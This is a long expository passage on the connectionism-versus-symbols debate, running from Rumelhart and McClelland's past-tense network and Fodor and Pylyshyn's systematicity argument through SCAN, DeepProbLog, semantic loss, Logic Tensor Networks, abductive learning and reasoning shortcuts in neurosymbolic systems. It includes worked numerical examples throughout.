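All the weights started at zero. Training followed a version of Rosenblatt's procedure, which raises or lowers the weights from the active input units whenever an output unit is wrong. The network first went through ten common verbs ten times. Eight were irregular, such as "go" and "come". It then went through those ten plus 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, another 190 times.

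The network did well on the first irregular verbs, but its performance fell when new verbs were added. For about 20 rounds, forms such as "goed" and "camed" were together stronger than the correct ones. The correct forms then gradually recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. Much as in children, errors like "wented" became more common over time relative to errors like "goed".

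Rumelhart and McClelland explained the dip with a toy network of eight input and eight output units. Each pattern had three active units, one from units 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule was to keep the first two and exchange 7 and 8, so that 2-5-8 became 2-5-7. One of the 18 patterns, 1-4-7, broke the rule by staying the same. The network was first trained on only this exception and one regular pattern, and it learned both fairly well. When it was then trained on all 18, the 17 regular patterns pushed the shared weights toward the exchange, and it began to get the exception wrong. After 500 rounds it got both the rule and the exception right nearly all the time. Such a network has no separate store for exceptions, so whatever it learns about one verb affects the others.

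A harder test used 86 verbs on which the larger network had not been trained. It got more than 90% of the output features right, but a set of features seldom specified one exact word. A separate program therefore looked for strings of sounds that fitted the features and gave each string a strength. For 48 of the 72 regular verbs in the test, the correct past tense was the only strong candidate. Another 12 had both the correct form and a wrong one as strong candidates, six had only wrong forms, and six had no strong candidate. For the irregular verbs "weep" and "cling", the network produced "wept" and "clung" as well as "weeped" and "clinged".

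### Pinker and Prince's objections

Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), judged these results more harshly. By their count, the network made serious errors on 20 of the 72 new regular verbs (28%). It gave "membled" for "mailed" and "toureder" for "toured", put a double ending on "type", and produced no strong candidate for "jump". Pinker and Prince thought some of these failures occurred because the network had no variable to represent the stem. A rule that adds an ending to a stem applies to any verb, whatever it sounds like, but the network connected particular sounds with particular sounds.

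They also found faults in the encoding. Oykangand, an Australian language, has the words *albal*, "straight", and *albalbal*, "ramrod straight". Both contain exactly the same groups of three sounds, so the network could not tell them apart. It could learn to reverse every word, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as to leave every word unchanged, although no human language forms words by reversal. "Ring" and "wring" sound alike, so the network had to give them the same past tense, but English speakers say "rang" and "wrung". Baseball commentators say a batter "flied out" because this verb comes from the noun "fly", but the network had no information about where a verb came from.

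Most of these faults are specific to the 1986 design. A network with a better code for the order of sounds can distinguish the two Oykangand words, and one that also receives a word's meaning can distinguish "ring" from "wring". The missing variable is a more general problem and became the centre of the later dispute.

Pinker and Prince's objection to the training schedule was just as damaging to the model as an account of children. The share of regular verbs in the training data jumped from 20% to 80% exactly when the network's performance began to fall. In records of children's speech, Pinker and Prince found that about half of the children's verbs were regular at every stage, with no jump before the first "goed" errors. The same problem arises with plurals. Nearly all English nouns have regular plurals, yet a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings before he first said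 "foots". Pinker and Prince also sketched a symbolic learner that strengthens a candidate rule each time a verb fits it. This learner can also move from "spoke" to "speaked", so the dip in performance is not by itself evidence for a network.

Later networks did much better on the task. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a modern network on about 4,000 verbs, and it got about 99% of new regular verbs right. A year later Maria Corkery and colleagues found that such networks matched people's judgements of invented verbs poorly, and that the results varied between training runs. McClelland and Patterson report that children acquire the regular past tense gradually and that people's use of it depends on a verb's sound and meaning, which they count as evidence against a uniform rule. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) concluded that it was unclear who had won. The 1986 network showed that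 regular behaviour and overgeneralised errors can occur without a written rule, but it was a poor model of how children learn.

### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), made a more general argument that did not depend on any particular network.

1. Symbolic theories and network theories both hold that the mind has states that represent the world. They disagree about how these states are organised.
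2. Thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think related things. Whoever can think "John loves Mary" can think "Mary loves John".
3. Symbolic structure explains this. If the first thought is an expression made of John, loves and Mary, then anyone who has it already has the parts of the second and the means of combining them.
4. The states of a network lack such structure. A researcher can label one unit "John loves Mary" and another "Mary loves John", but the labels share words only on paper. Nothing prevents a network from having one unit without the other.
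5. Somebody could build a network that does have structured expressions and processes that depend on the structure. It would then be an implementation of a symbol system, as a circuit board is, and would tell psychologists nothing new about how thought is organised.

The conclusion is that networks may describe how the brain carries out symbolic thought but cannot replace symbols in a theory of the mind. *Systematicity redux* states the last two steps as a dilemma: a network theory either fails to explain systematicity or offers no alternative to a language of thought.

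Some thought may not be systematic, despite what the example suggests. A person who could think of John loving Mary but not of Mary loving John would be very strange. But the best evidence that thought is systematic comes from people who use language, and their language is already systematic. Reasoning is also less systematic than understanding, since people judge the same form of argument differently depending on whether they believe its conclusion.

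Symbolic structure also does not guarantee systematicity by itself. A programmer can write a symbolic system whose grammar allows "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Its expressions are structured, but the system is not systematic. It becomes systematic only if the grammar treats all names alike, which is an additional assumption. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa later raised this problem for both symbolic and network theories.

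The claim that networks lack structure was the weakest of the five. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that several researchers had already built networks with structured representations. The argument then depends on whether such networks merely implement symbolic systems. Pinker and Prince, who also defended rules, had described an intermediate possibility, in which the operations that networks perform easily lead researchers to a new set of symbols and rules. Such a network would change the theory of thought without abolishing symbols.

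### Smolensky's tensor products

Smolensky answered Fodor and Pylyshyn with a general method for putting symbolic structures into vectors, and published the full mathematics in 1990. He described a structure as a set of roles and the things that fill them. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of lover and Mary the role of loved. Every filler and every role has its own vector. The outer product f ⊗ r binds filler f to role r. It is a grid of numbers in which the entry in row i and column j is fᵢ × rⱼ. The whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

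S = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

To find out what fills a role, one multiplies the grid by the vector of that role. For a single binding the result is

(f ⊗ r) · q = f × (r · q)

where r · q is the sum of the products of matching entries. If all role vectors have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another, r · q is 1 when q is the right role and 0 when it is any other. The filler then comes out exactly.

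Two dimensions are enough for an example. Let John be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), lover (1, 0) and loved (0, 1). A semicolon marks the start of a new row.

- John as lover: (1, 2) ⊗ (1, 0) = [1 0; 2 0]
- Mary as loved: (3, 1) ⊗ (0, 1) = [0 3; 0 1]
- "John loves Mary": [1 3; 2 1]

Multiplying the last grid by (1, 0) gives (1, 2), which is John, and multiplying it by (0, 1) gives (3, 1), which is Mary. "Mary loves John" is a different grid, [3 1; 1 2]. Adding the two names would give (4, 3) for both sentences.

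In this example John occupies the first column, as in an ordinary table, but he doesn't need a separate place. If the vectors are instead (0.6, 0.8) for lover and (−0.8, 0.6) for loved, which are also at right angles, "John loves Mary" becomes [−1.8 2.6; 0.4 2.2]. Every number now combines values from John and Mary, yet multiplying the matrix by (0.6, 0.8) still gives exactly (1, 2), the vector for John.

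Trouble starts when the roles overlap. Keep (1, 0) for lover but use (0.6, 0.8) for loved, so that the product of the two roles is 0.6 instead of 0. The sentence becomes [2.8 2.4; 2.6 0.8]. Asking for the lover now gives

(2.8, 2.6) = John + 0.6 × Mary

This vector is about 1.9 away from John and 1.6 away from Mary, so a program that chooses the nearest known name would answer "Mary". Asking who is loved gives (3.6, 2.2), which is also nearest to Mary, so the program would read the sentence as "Mary loves Mary".

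A better choice of multiplier removes this interference. The vector (1, −0.75) gives 1 with the lover role and 0 with the loved role, and multiplying the grid by it returns exactly (1, 2). Such a multiplier exists for every role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Two dimensions allow only two such roles, so a third causes some interference unless the role vectors have more dimensions. The grids also grow quickly. With 100 numbers for a filler and 10 for a role, a simple sentence takes 1,000 numbers, a sentence inside another sentence takes 10,000, and a further level of nesting takes 100,000.

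Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts of a tensor product are not real parts. In the written sentence "John loves Mary", the word "John" is on the page and can have effects. John's vector is not present in the grid of mixed numbers until something extracts it, so in their view it cannot cause anything. This seems too strict. Extracting the vector means multiplying by a role vector, which is only a weighted sum of the kind the next layer of a network computes anyway, so replacing John with Bill changes what that layer does. Fodor and McLaughlin raised a better objection when they asked why a mind would have to be systematic. Smolensky had chosen vectors that let any name fill any role, but another designer could give "John as lover" an unrelated vector. Aizawa's point implies that symbolic theories also need to explain why a mind would have to be systematic.

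Tensor products thus show that a vector can have the structure of a sentence. They do not show how a network would come to use such vectors, because in 1990 a person supplied the roles, the fillers and the method of combining them. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several other networks that supposedly met the challenge, but notes that it was generally unclear whether they did. Researchers then began to test directly what networks and people do with new combinations.

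### Infants and invented commands

In 1999 the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues played strings of syllables to seven-month-old infants for two minutes. Some infants heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB, as in "ga ti ti". The test used entirely new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants attended longer to the pattern they had not heard before. Marcus concluded that they had learned a relation between variables, namely that the third item is the same as the first.

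A simple network has difficulty with this. If every syllable has its own output unit, the unit for "wo" is never on during training, so the network learns only to keep it off. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman got a network to distinguish the patterns by first training it to judge whether successive syllables were the same. Marcus objected that this training supplied the relation the network had to discover. In 2023 Andreea Geambaşu and colleagues repeated the infant study with the original sounds and 96 infants in four laboratories, and found no difference in looking time. The original result is therefore weak evidence about what infants do, but the patterns are still a clear test for networks, and researchers have since used them to study mechanisms inside language models.

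Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni designed a larger test, SCAN, in 2018. It has 20,910 commands in simple English, each paired with the correct sequence of actions, such as "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, and varied which commands they held back from training.

| Commands held back for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
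| Combinations with "turn left" | About 90% |
| Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |
| Commands needing longer action sequences than any in training | About 21% |

In the "jump" test, the networks saw "jump" only by itself during training, along with "walk twice", "run twice" and many other combinations. They could almost never carry out "jump twice", as one would expect from Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. They managed combinations with "turn left" because its action also occurs in other commands, such as "walk left", so they had practised using it in longer sequences.

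In 2023 Lake and Baroni obtained a very different result from a transformer by changing its training. The network practised on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own invented grammar. Each task gave it some example instructions with their answers, then a new instruction. Because the meanings of the words kept changing, it could not memorise them and had to work them out from the examples. On an invented language with words such as "dax" and coloured circles as answers, 25 people answered systematically 81% of the time, and the network's sampled answers were systematic 82% of the time. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people. With similar training, its error rate on SCAN's "jump" test was below 1%.

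This shows that a standard network can learn to combine words systematically without a symbolic component. But it needed a great deal of practice on tasks designed for this purpose, which its designers generated from symbolic grammars. The network still failed when SCAN required longer action sequences than it had practised. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues had already solved that problem with a language model, which broke each command into parts and translated them one after another, with its earlier answers in view. Given 14 worked examples, the model got at least 99% right on SCAN's length test. Its written steps served some of the same functions as stored expressions in a symbolic program.

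### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers can no longer learn much from SCAN about the strongest models, which now write long programs and prove new theorems. They have recently studied what kind of training makes a network systematic. Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug found in 2025 that larger networks and more data can be enough to make a network systematic, provided that the training tasks cover the possible combinations well. In the same year, Tim Woydt and colleagues argued that the method of 2023 works only in a narrow setting, and that networks still lack human-like systematicity. These positions are compatible, since a network can handle new combinations of the kind it was trained on and fail on another kind.

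In *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) asked whether a network can reason systematically once it has connected its symbols to pictures, or whether it must learn this separately. They used images of puzzles such as Sudoku and tested three kinds of novelty. In the first, the training puzzles had clues from 0 to 4 and the test puzzles had clues from 5 to 9. In the second, the test puzzles added arithmetic rules to the rule from training that all numbers in a row must differ. The third required longer chains of reasoning. Their system keeps a probability for every possible digit in each cell and adjusts these probabilities step by step to satisfy logical rules. It achieved high accuracy on all three tests. A version trained to give the finished solution in a single step failed to generalise, and a version without training on images also did much worse.

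Shahid and Rothe conclude that grounding is necessary but that reasoning needs its own training objective. The comparison only partly supports this. The version that solved puzzles in one step also lacked the machinery for repeated reasoning, so its failure may not be due to the training objective. The arithmetic test is also easier than it sounds, because Shahid and Rothe wrote the new rules into the system as logical formulas, so it did not have to discover them from examples.

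## Learning digits from their sums: DeepProbLog

In the Sudoku experiments of 2026, people wrote the rules and the system learned to read the puzzles. Researchers have studied this arrangement most often on a smaller task, adding two handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Each training example consists of two images and the sum of their digits. The images have no labels of their own, so a sum of 8 could come from 3 and 5, 0 and 8, or several other pairs. The system also receives the rule of addition, and it has to learn what each digit looks like from many such examples.

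Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) introduced the task in *DeepProbLog* to demonstrate a programming language of the same name. Most earlier work was an attempt to imitate logic inside a neural network, but Manhaeve and colleagues started from an existing logic language and added as little as possible to it.

### A network inside a logic program

The existing language was ProbLog, in which facts have probabilities. In a standard example, an earthquake has probability 0.2, a burglary has probability 0.1, and either one sets off an alarm. Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5, and calls if she does. ProbLog treats the three facts as independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of any combination of true and false. Adding the probabilities of the combinations in which the rules imply that Mary calls gives 0.14, the probability that she calls.

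DeepProbLog adds the neural predicate, whose probabilities come from the outputs of a network and not from the programmer. The program for adding digits has only two lines. One declares the neural predicate digit and connects it to a network, which takes an image and gives a probability for each value from 0 to 9. The other is the rule of addition, which in ordinary logical notation reads

digit(A, m) ∧ digit(B, n) → sum(A, B, m + n)

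If image A shows the digit m and image B shows the digit n, the sum of the two digits is m + n. People supply the vocabulary of digits and this rule, and the network has to learn which images each digit refers to from labels that give only the sum.

### From the sum back to the digits

DeepProbLog calculates the probability of an answer from every assignment of concepts that would produce it. In a simplified form of the formula that Marconato and colleagues give for systems of this type,

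P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x), over every c that gives y under the rules

Here x is the input, y is the answer, and c contains one value for each concept, in this case two digits. Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being a 5. It gives the second 0.7 of being a 5 and 0.3 of being a 3. Two readings add up to 8:

P(sum = 8) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62

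Training tries to increase ln P, the logarithm of this probability. For the first image, the slope of ln P is 0.7/0.62 = 1.13 with respect to the probability of a 3, and 0.3/0.62 = 0.48 with respect to the probability of a 5. The network can't raise both, because its probabilities have to add up to 1. What it adjusts are the scores behind the probabilities. Applying the chain rule to the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives a simple result:

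slope of ln P for the score of digit k = P(k | sum) − P(k)

P(k) is the probability the network now gives to k, and P(k | sum) is the probability of k once the sum is known. The reading 3 + 5 accounts for 0.56 of the 0.62, or 90%, and 5 + 3 for the other 10%.

| Image and digit | Probability now | Probability given the sum | Slope for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image, 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
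| First image, 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Second image, 5 | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| Second image, 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 |

A training step therefore makes 3 + 5 more probable and 5 + 3 less probable. The gradient is twice as large for the second image because the network's prediction for it was less certain.

At the start of training the network has no such preferences. If every digit has probability 0.1, the nine pairs that add up to 8 are equally likely, so the example raises the scores for 0 to 8 very slightly and lowers the score for 9. A sum of 0 or 18 is far more informative, because only one pair produces it. Once the network can recognise a zero, the sum in any example that contains one is in effect the label of the other image.

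Knowing the sum multiplies the probability of every consistent reading by the same factor, so the most probable of these readings gains the most. If the first image is really a 5, the step above makes the network worse, and other examples have to correct it. They do not always succeed, because a network can produce right sums from wrong digits, as the next section explains.

### What the rule is worth

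In an extended version of the paper, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary image-recognition network that received the same images and sums but no rule.

| Numbers to add | Training examples | Network alone | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit each | 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| One digit each | 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| One digit each | 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |
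| Two digits each | 15,000 | 60.9% | 95.2% |
| Two digits each | 1,500 | 1.3% | 87.2% |
| Two digits each | 150 | 0.8% | 72.7% |

The advantage is largest when data are scarce, although with 300 examples DeepProbLog's accuracy varied between runs by about 25 points either way. The network on its own has to learn which of 19 sums goes with each of 100 pairs of digits, or, for two-digit numbers, which of 199 sums goes with each of 10,000 pairs. DeepProbLog's network only has to tell ten digits apart. The comparison therefore measures how much having the rule of addition helps, and is little evidence that DeepProbLog is the best way to use it.

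DeepProbLog also learned faster. In the 2018 experiments, it overtook the ordinary network after a few thousand training steps. A second baseline, which processed the two images separately with shared weights, was better than the ordinary network in both learning speed and final accuracy, but worse than DeepProbLog in both.

The most useful result is that the digit network worked in a new program without further training. Manhaeve and colleagues trained it on one-digit sums and then put it into a program for adding two-digit numbers, which differs only in a rule for turning a list of digits into a number. It got 93.4% of the sums right, not significantly different from the 95.2% it reached when trained on two-digit sums. The 2018 version had passed a similar test with three-digit numbers.

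A program can also describe faults in the data. When random numbers replaced 60% of the labels, accuracy fell to 52.7% for the network alone and 92.9% for DeepProbLog. Manhaeve and colleagues then added to the program the possibility that a label was random, and had the system learn how probable this was. With 80% of the labels replaced, this version got 73.2% of the test sums right, against 46.4% for the original program and 8.8% for the network alone. It estimated the share of random labels at 80.3%.

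### The cost of exact inference

The number of possible readings grows from 100 for two images of single digits to 10^30 for two 15-digit numbers. The general problem, adding up the weights of all the assignments that satisfy a logical formula, is #P-complete. This means it is as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and no known method is fast in every case.

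DeepProbLog reduces the work by compiling each query into a circuit of additions and multiplications. In the alarm example, going through all eight combinations of the three facts repeats many of the same calculations. The circuit does the job in one line:

0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14

The brackets contain the probability of an earthquake plus the probability of a burglary without an earthquake. These two cases can't both happen, so adding them counts nothing twice. The circuit also gives the slopes for training, which here are 0.45 for the earthquake and 0.4 for the burglary. The computation time is proportional to the circuit's size.

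A compiled circuit can be reused with new probabilities. All examples with the same sum share a circuit, so the one-digit task needs only 19 circuits. In that task, preparing and compiling a query took about 0.01 seconds, and evaluating the network and circuit took 0.002 seconds. In a poker task, which had the largest program, these steps took 1.3 and 0.05 seconds.

Compiling helps only if the formula has a reasonably small circuit. In *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026) timed several systems on the same tasks. DeepProbLog needed 5.8 milliseconds per training example for digit sums, slightly less than Scallop, a similar system that can save time by keeping only the most probable proofs. For the task of deciding whether a picture contained a red shape above a blue circle, DeepProbLog needed 755 milliseconds and Scallop needed 13.

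A program can do long addition with probabilities by working through the columns from right to left, as a person does on paper. The carry is never more than 1, so each column has 200 cases, from 100 pairs of digits and two possible carries. Two 100-digit numbers therefore require 20,000 cases instead of 10^200 readings.

*DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that can exploit this kind of structure. It attaches probabilities to the steps of a proof, whereas DeepProbLog attaches them to facts. A network takes the whole current goal as input and gives a probability to each possible next step. The probability of a proof is the product of its steps' probabilities, and the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of its successful proofs. If there are few enough intermediate goals, the system calculates each one once and reuses the result.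 Otherwise, it samples proofs and uses reinforcement learning to learn which steps tend to succeed.

On 15-digit numbers, the exact version of DeepProofLog got 80.8% of sums right after 42 minutes of training. DeepSoftLog, an earlier exact system, got 77.1% after 22 hours. With 100 digits, every rival system exceeded the 24-hour limit, while exact DeepProofLog finished in under two hours and got 37.8% right. With 500 digits, it got 6.0% right. Such a sum is normally right only if the network classifies all 1,000 digits correctly, so 6% corresponds to about 99.7% accuracy per digit. The version that samples proofs got no sums right with 100 or more digits.

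These gains depend on the regular structure of addition. Jiao and colleagues also tested DeepProofLog on filling in missing links between English word meanings, using a score that reaches 1 if the system always ranks the right answer first. It scored 0.834, compared with 0.833 for the neural method whose output it started from.

### Three other ways to train through rules

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turned a rule into a penalty that a programmer can add to the loss of any network. For a rule α and output probabilities pᵢ, the semantic loss is

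L(α, p) = −ln Σ Π pᵢ Π (1 − pᵢ)

The sum runs over every assignment that satisfies the rule. Within each assignment, the first product covers the true variables and the second covers the false ones. If two outputs have probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, and the rule is that exactly one of them is true, the sum is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, which is again 0.62. For digit addition, semantic loss is the quantity that DeepProbLog minimises.

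The penalty depends only on what the rule means, so rewriting the rule in an equivalent form does not change the penalty. Xu and colleagues proved that no other function, apart from multiples of this one, meets a short list of such requirements. The penalty also works on unlabelled images, since a network can satisfy "exactly one digit" only by giving one digit a high probability and the others low ones. With 100 labelled MNIST images and the rest unlabelled, semantic loss raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. A simpler penalty on uncertainty reached 96.3%, so most of the gain did not require logic.

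Semantic loss does not guarantee that a trained network will follow the rule, because the network makes its predictions without it. Xu and colleagues tested semantic loss on finding the shortest path through a 4 × 4 grid. The share of outputs that followed the rule by forming a valid path rose from 7% to 70%, and the share that were entirely correct rose from 6% to 29%.

Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, avoid the sum over assignments by using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Each predicate is a function, usually a network, that gives a truth value between 0 and 1. If A and B have truth values a and b, a common choice of formulas, given in *logLTN* (2023), is

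- not A: 1 − a
- A and B: ab
- A or B: a + b − ab

"For all" and "there exists" become kinds of average over the truth values u₁ to uₙ of n examples. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), which applies the method to cases such as loan applications, uses

- for all: 1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − uᵢ)^p)^(1/p)
- there exists: ((1/n) Σ uᵢ^p)^(1/p)

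A larger p makes "for all" stricter. For the values 1, 1, 1 and 0, "for all" has a truth value of 0.75 when p = 1 and 0.5 when p = 2. Training minimises 1 minus the combined truth value of the rules.

With these formulas, the truth value of "3 and 5, or 5 and 3" in the digit example is 0.56 + 0.06 − 0.56 × 0.06, or about 0.59. The formula for "or" subtracts an overlap that does not exist, because the first image cannot be both a 3 and a 5. Equivalent statements can also get different values. If A has the value 0.8, "A and A" has the value 0.64. Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of the rule "exactly one digit". One always had the value 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, so the network could learn nothing useful from either.

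Logic Tensor Networks can express relations and quantifiers, and they don't have to go through every assignment. But Marconato and colleagues note that the highest truth value may not correspond to any true-or-false solution of the rules. Training is also more likely to get stuck at a poor solution, and the final predictions can break the rules.

Abductive learning leaves the logic exact and does not need slopes through it at all. Wang-Zhou Dai and colleagues introduced it in *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018). Training repeats a few steps, which *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) sets out:

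1. The network gives each image a label.
2. A logical reasoner checks whether these labels and the rules imply the known answer.
3. If they don't, the reasoner looks for revised labels that do.
4. The network trains on the revised labels as if they were correct.

Marconato and colleagues write the third step as

ĉ = argmin d(c̄, c′), over every c′ that gives y under the rules

Here c̄ is the network's best guess and d measures how far another set of labels is from it. Suppose the images show 3 and 5, the network reads 3 and 6, and the known sum is 8. Changing one label gives either 3 and 5 or 2 and 6. If the reasoner picks 2 and 6, the network trains on two wrong labels, although it had misread only one image. Later rounds can reinforce the error. The advantages are that the method works with any reasoner, including an ordinary logic program, and that the final answers always follow from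 the rules.

A softer version spreads the labels over all consistent readings according to their probability. In the earlier example, the first image would get 0.90 for 3 and 0.10 for 5, and the training step would again be the difference between these values and the network's output. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, show that this version optimizes the same objective as semantic loss. The choice between DeepProbLog, semantic loss and exact soft abduction therefore affects what happens at prediction time more than what the network learns.

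Gao and Jiang also analysed when such training can still change the labels, using a simplified model in which any two sets of labels that fit the rules differ in at least two places. In this model, once the network's predictions satisfy all the rules with a probability above one half, further training in suitably small steps keeps the current labels, even if they are wrong.

### When nobody supplies the rules

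All these methods need someone who can write down the rule, though DeepProbLog can learn a missing part of it. Manhaeve and colleagues gave it a sorting program that didn't specify when to swap two neighbouring numbers. DeepProbLog learned this from lists of two numbers and then sorted lists of 64 without a mistake.

Early work on abductive learning required the system to discover more. The data were images of handwritten equations, some correct and some not. According to *ChatABL* (2023), the system had to recognise the symbols and also work out which operation the equations used. Its background knowledge covered only the structure of an equation and the general form of a bitwise operation.

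In 2021 Dai and Stephen Muggleton published Meta_Abd, which searches for a logic program and the image labels together. In one task it received sequences of digit images, each labelled only with the sum or product of its digits. The training data did not specify which operation to use. For each candidate program, Meta_Abd works out which digits would give the right answers. It prefers short programs and digits to which its neural network already assigns a high probability, and the network then trains on those digits. The search found a program that combines the first two numbers, puts the result back at the front of the list, and repeats until one number is left. Because it was recursive, the program also worked on longer sequences than those in training. In another task Meta_Abd learned a definition of a sorted list, then used it in a program for sorting. It built its programs from parts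 that people supplied, including the ten digits and basic operations such as adding two numbers.

The Apperception Engine, which Richard Evans and colleagues also described in 2021, does not need answers to train on. It receives a sequence of observations and searches for a theory that reproduces them. The theory consists of initial facts, rules for how the facts change, and constraints on what can be true together, and it may include objects hidden from view. Evans and colleagues tested the engine on simple tunes, grids of cells that change by fixed rules, objects that pass behind one another, and number and letter series from intelligence tests. It had to predict later observations, reconstruct earlier ones and fill in missing ones. It did much better than the neural networks they compared it with, and about as well as people on the intelligence tests.

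In these experiments the observations were already symbols. A later version added a small neural network whose weights can take only two values, and expressed the network as a logic program so that one solver could search for the weights and the rules at the same time. The system learned to recognise the objects in pixel images of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a grid, and found rules for how those objects move. The solver has to search through combinations of weights without a gradient, which limits the method to very small networks and simple images.

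## Right answers from wrong symbols: reasoning shortcuts

The self-driving car from the first example has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose its engineers trained the concept extractor only on whether to stop, and the network learned to switch on red_light for both pedestrians and red lights, and never to switch on pedestrian. The car does as well in training as one that can tell the two apart. The engineers then use the same network in an ambulance, with a new rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. When somebody steps into the road during an emergency, the network switches on red_light but not pedestrian, so the ambulance keeps going.

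Marconato and colleagues, whose review uses this example, call this a reasoning shortcut: the system assigns the wrong meanings to concepts but still gets the correct final answers. The shortcut can also mislead people who never change the rules. If the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation will be that the light is red. An engineer might formally prove that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is on, but the proof would be useless because that concept doesn't represent pedestrians. A shortcut is harmless only if people need nothing from the system except the answers it was trained to give.

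### Why more data may not help

A smaller example has few enough wrong meanings to list. The training set has two items, a picture of 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and a picture of 3 and 2 with the sum 5. One network reads each digit separately. It could read all four digits correctly, but it could also read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0, and six add up to 5. So 60 readings fit the data, and 59 of them are wrong.

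Two more training examples would solve the problem. An example showing that two 5s add up to 10 would force the network to read 5 as 5, and the first sum would then determine the 4. An example showing that 5 and 3 add up to 8 would determine the 3, and the remaining sum would then determine the 2.

For other rules, no amount of data is enough. A concept vector lists one value for each concept, such as (1, 0) for a pedestrian and no red light. DeepProbLog and similar systems add up the probabilities of all the vectors that produce a label. Moving probability from one of these vectors to another does not change the label's probability, so training does not favor the right one. Marconato and colleagues show that if several concept vectors give the same label, even unlimited data without errors does not single out the intended concepts. Their proof takes a perfect concept extractor and, wherever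 it outputs one of these vectors, substitutes another with the same label. The altered extractor fits every example just as well.

The proof assumes that the network can learn any mapping from pictures to concepts. Real networks learn some mappings much more easily than others, so training may not end in a shortcut even when the proof shows that one exists.

### Counting the shortcuts

Researchers can count the shortcuts in a task before training anything. Let g be the true concept vector of a picture, α(g) the vector the network outputs for it, and β the rule that turns concept vectors into labels. In the simplest case α is deterministic, so that each true vector always leads to the same output. The number of deterministic shortcuts is then

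(number of mappings α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

The 1 stands for the correct mapping. For the driving rule, with training data that cover every combination, the count goes as follows.

| Pedestrian, red light | Label | Outputs that keep the label right | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | go | (0, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | stop | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 3 |
| (1, 0) | stop | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 3 |
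| (1, 1) | stop | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 3 |

The choices are independent, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings keep every label right, and 26 of them are wrong. In general, a label shared by M concept vectors multiplies the count by M^M. Nine pairs of digits add up to 8, so a network that reads both digits at once can map those pairs in 9^9, or about 387 million, ways that keep the label right.

The count falls sharply if the network computes each concept only from its own part of the input. Suppose that pedestrian depends only on the road and red_light only on the traffic light. An empty road with no red light means "go", so both concepts have to be off. If a pedestrian appears, the label changes to "stop", but the part of the picture that determines red_light stays the same, so pedestrian has to come on. The same argument applies to the traffic light, which leaves only the correct mapping.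 The training pictures must include all these combinations. If every pedestrian in them appeared with a red light, pedestrian could always stay off without causing a mistake.

Processing each input separately does not always rule out shortcuts. For exclusive or on two handwritten bits, 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 mappings give the right answers when one network reads both bits together. When it reads them separately, only two do, the correct mapping and one that swaps 0 and 1. Swapping them does not change whether two bits differ, so no amount of data can rule out this shortcut.

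Digit addition is safer. Suppose the same classifier reads both images, and the training data contain all pairs, including doubles such as two 7s. If the classifier reads the digit a as h(a), the doubles require

h(a) + h(a) = a + a

and therefore h(a) = a for every digit. No shortcut remains. According to Marconato and colleagues, Wang and colleagues turned this argument into a guarantee in 2023. If one classifier reads all the parts of the input and every double has a different label, reducing the error on labels toward zero also reduces the error on concepts toward zero. The guarantee covers the standard digit task from the DeepProbLog experiments, though training can still get stuck before the labels are right. It does not cover exclusive or, where both doubles have the label 0.

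DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning have the same deterministic shortcuts, because all three give the same label once the network is certain of its concepts. A network can also mix several shortcuts by spreading its probability over them. For DeepProbLog and semantic loss, such mixtures exist only if there are deterministic shortcuts.

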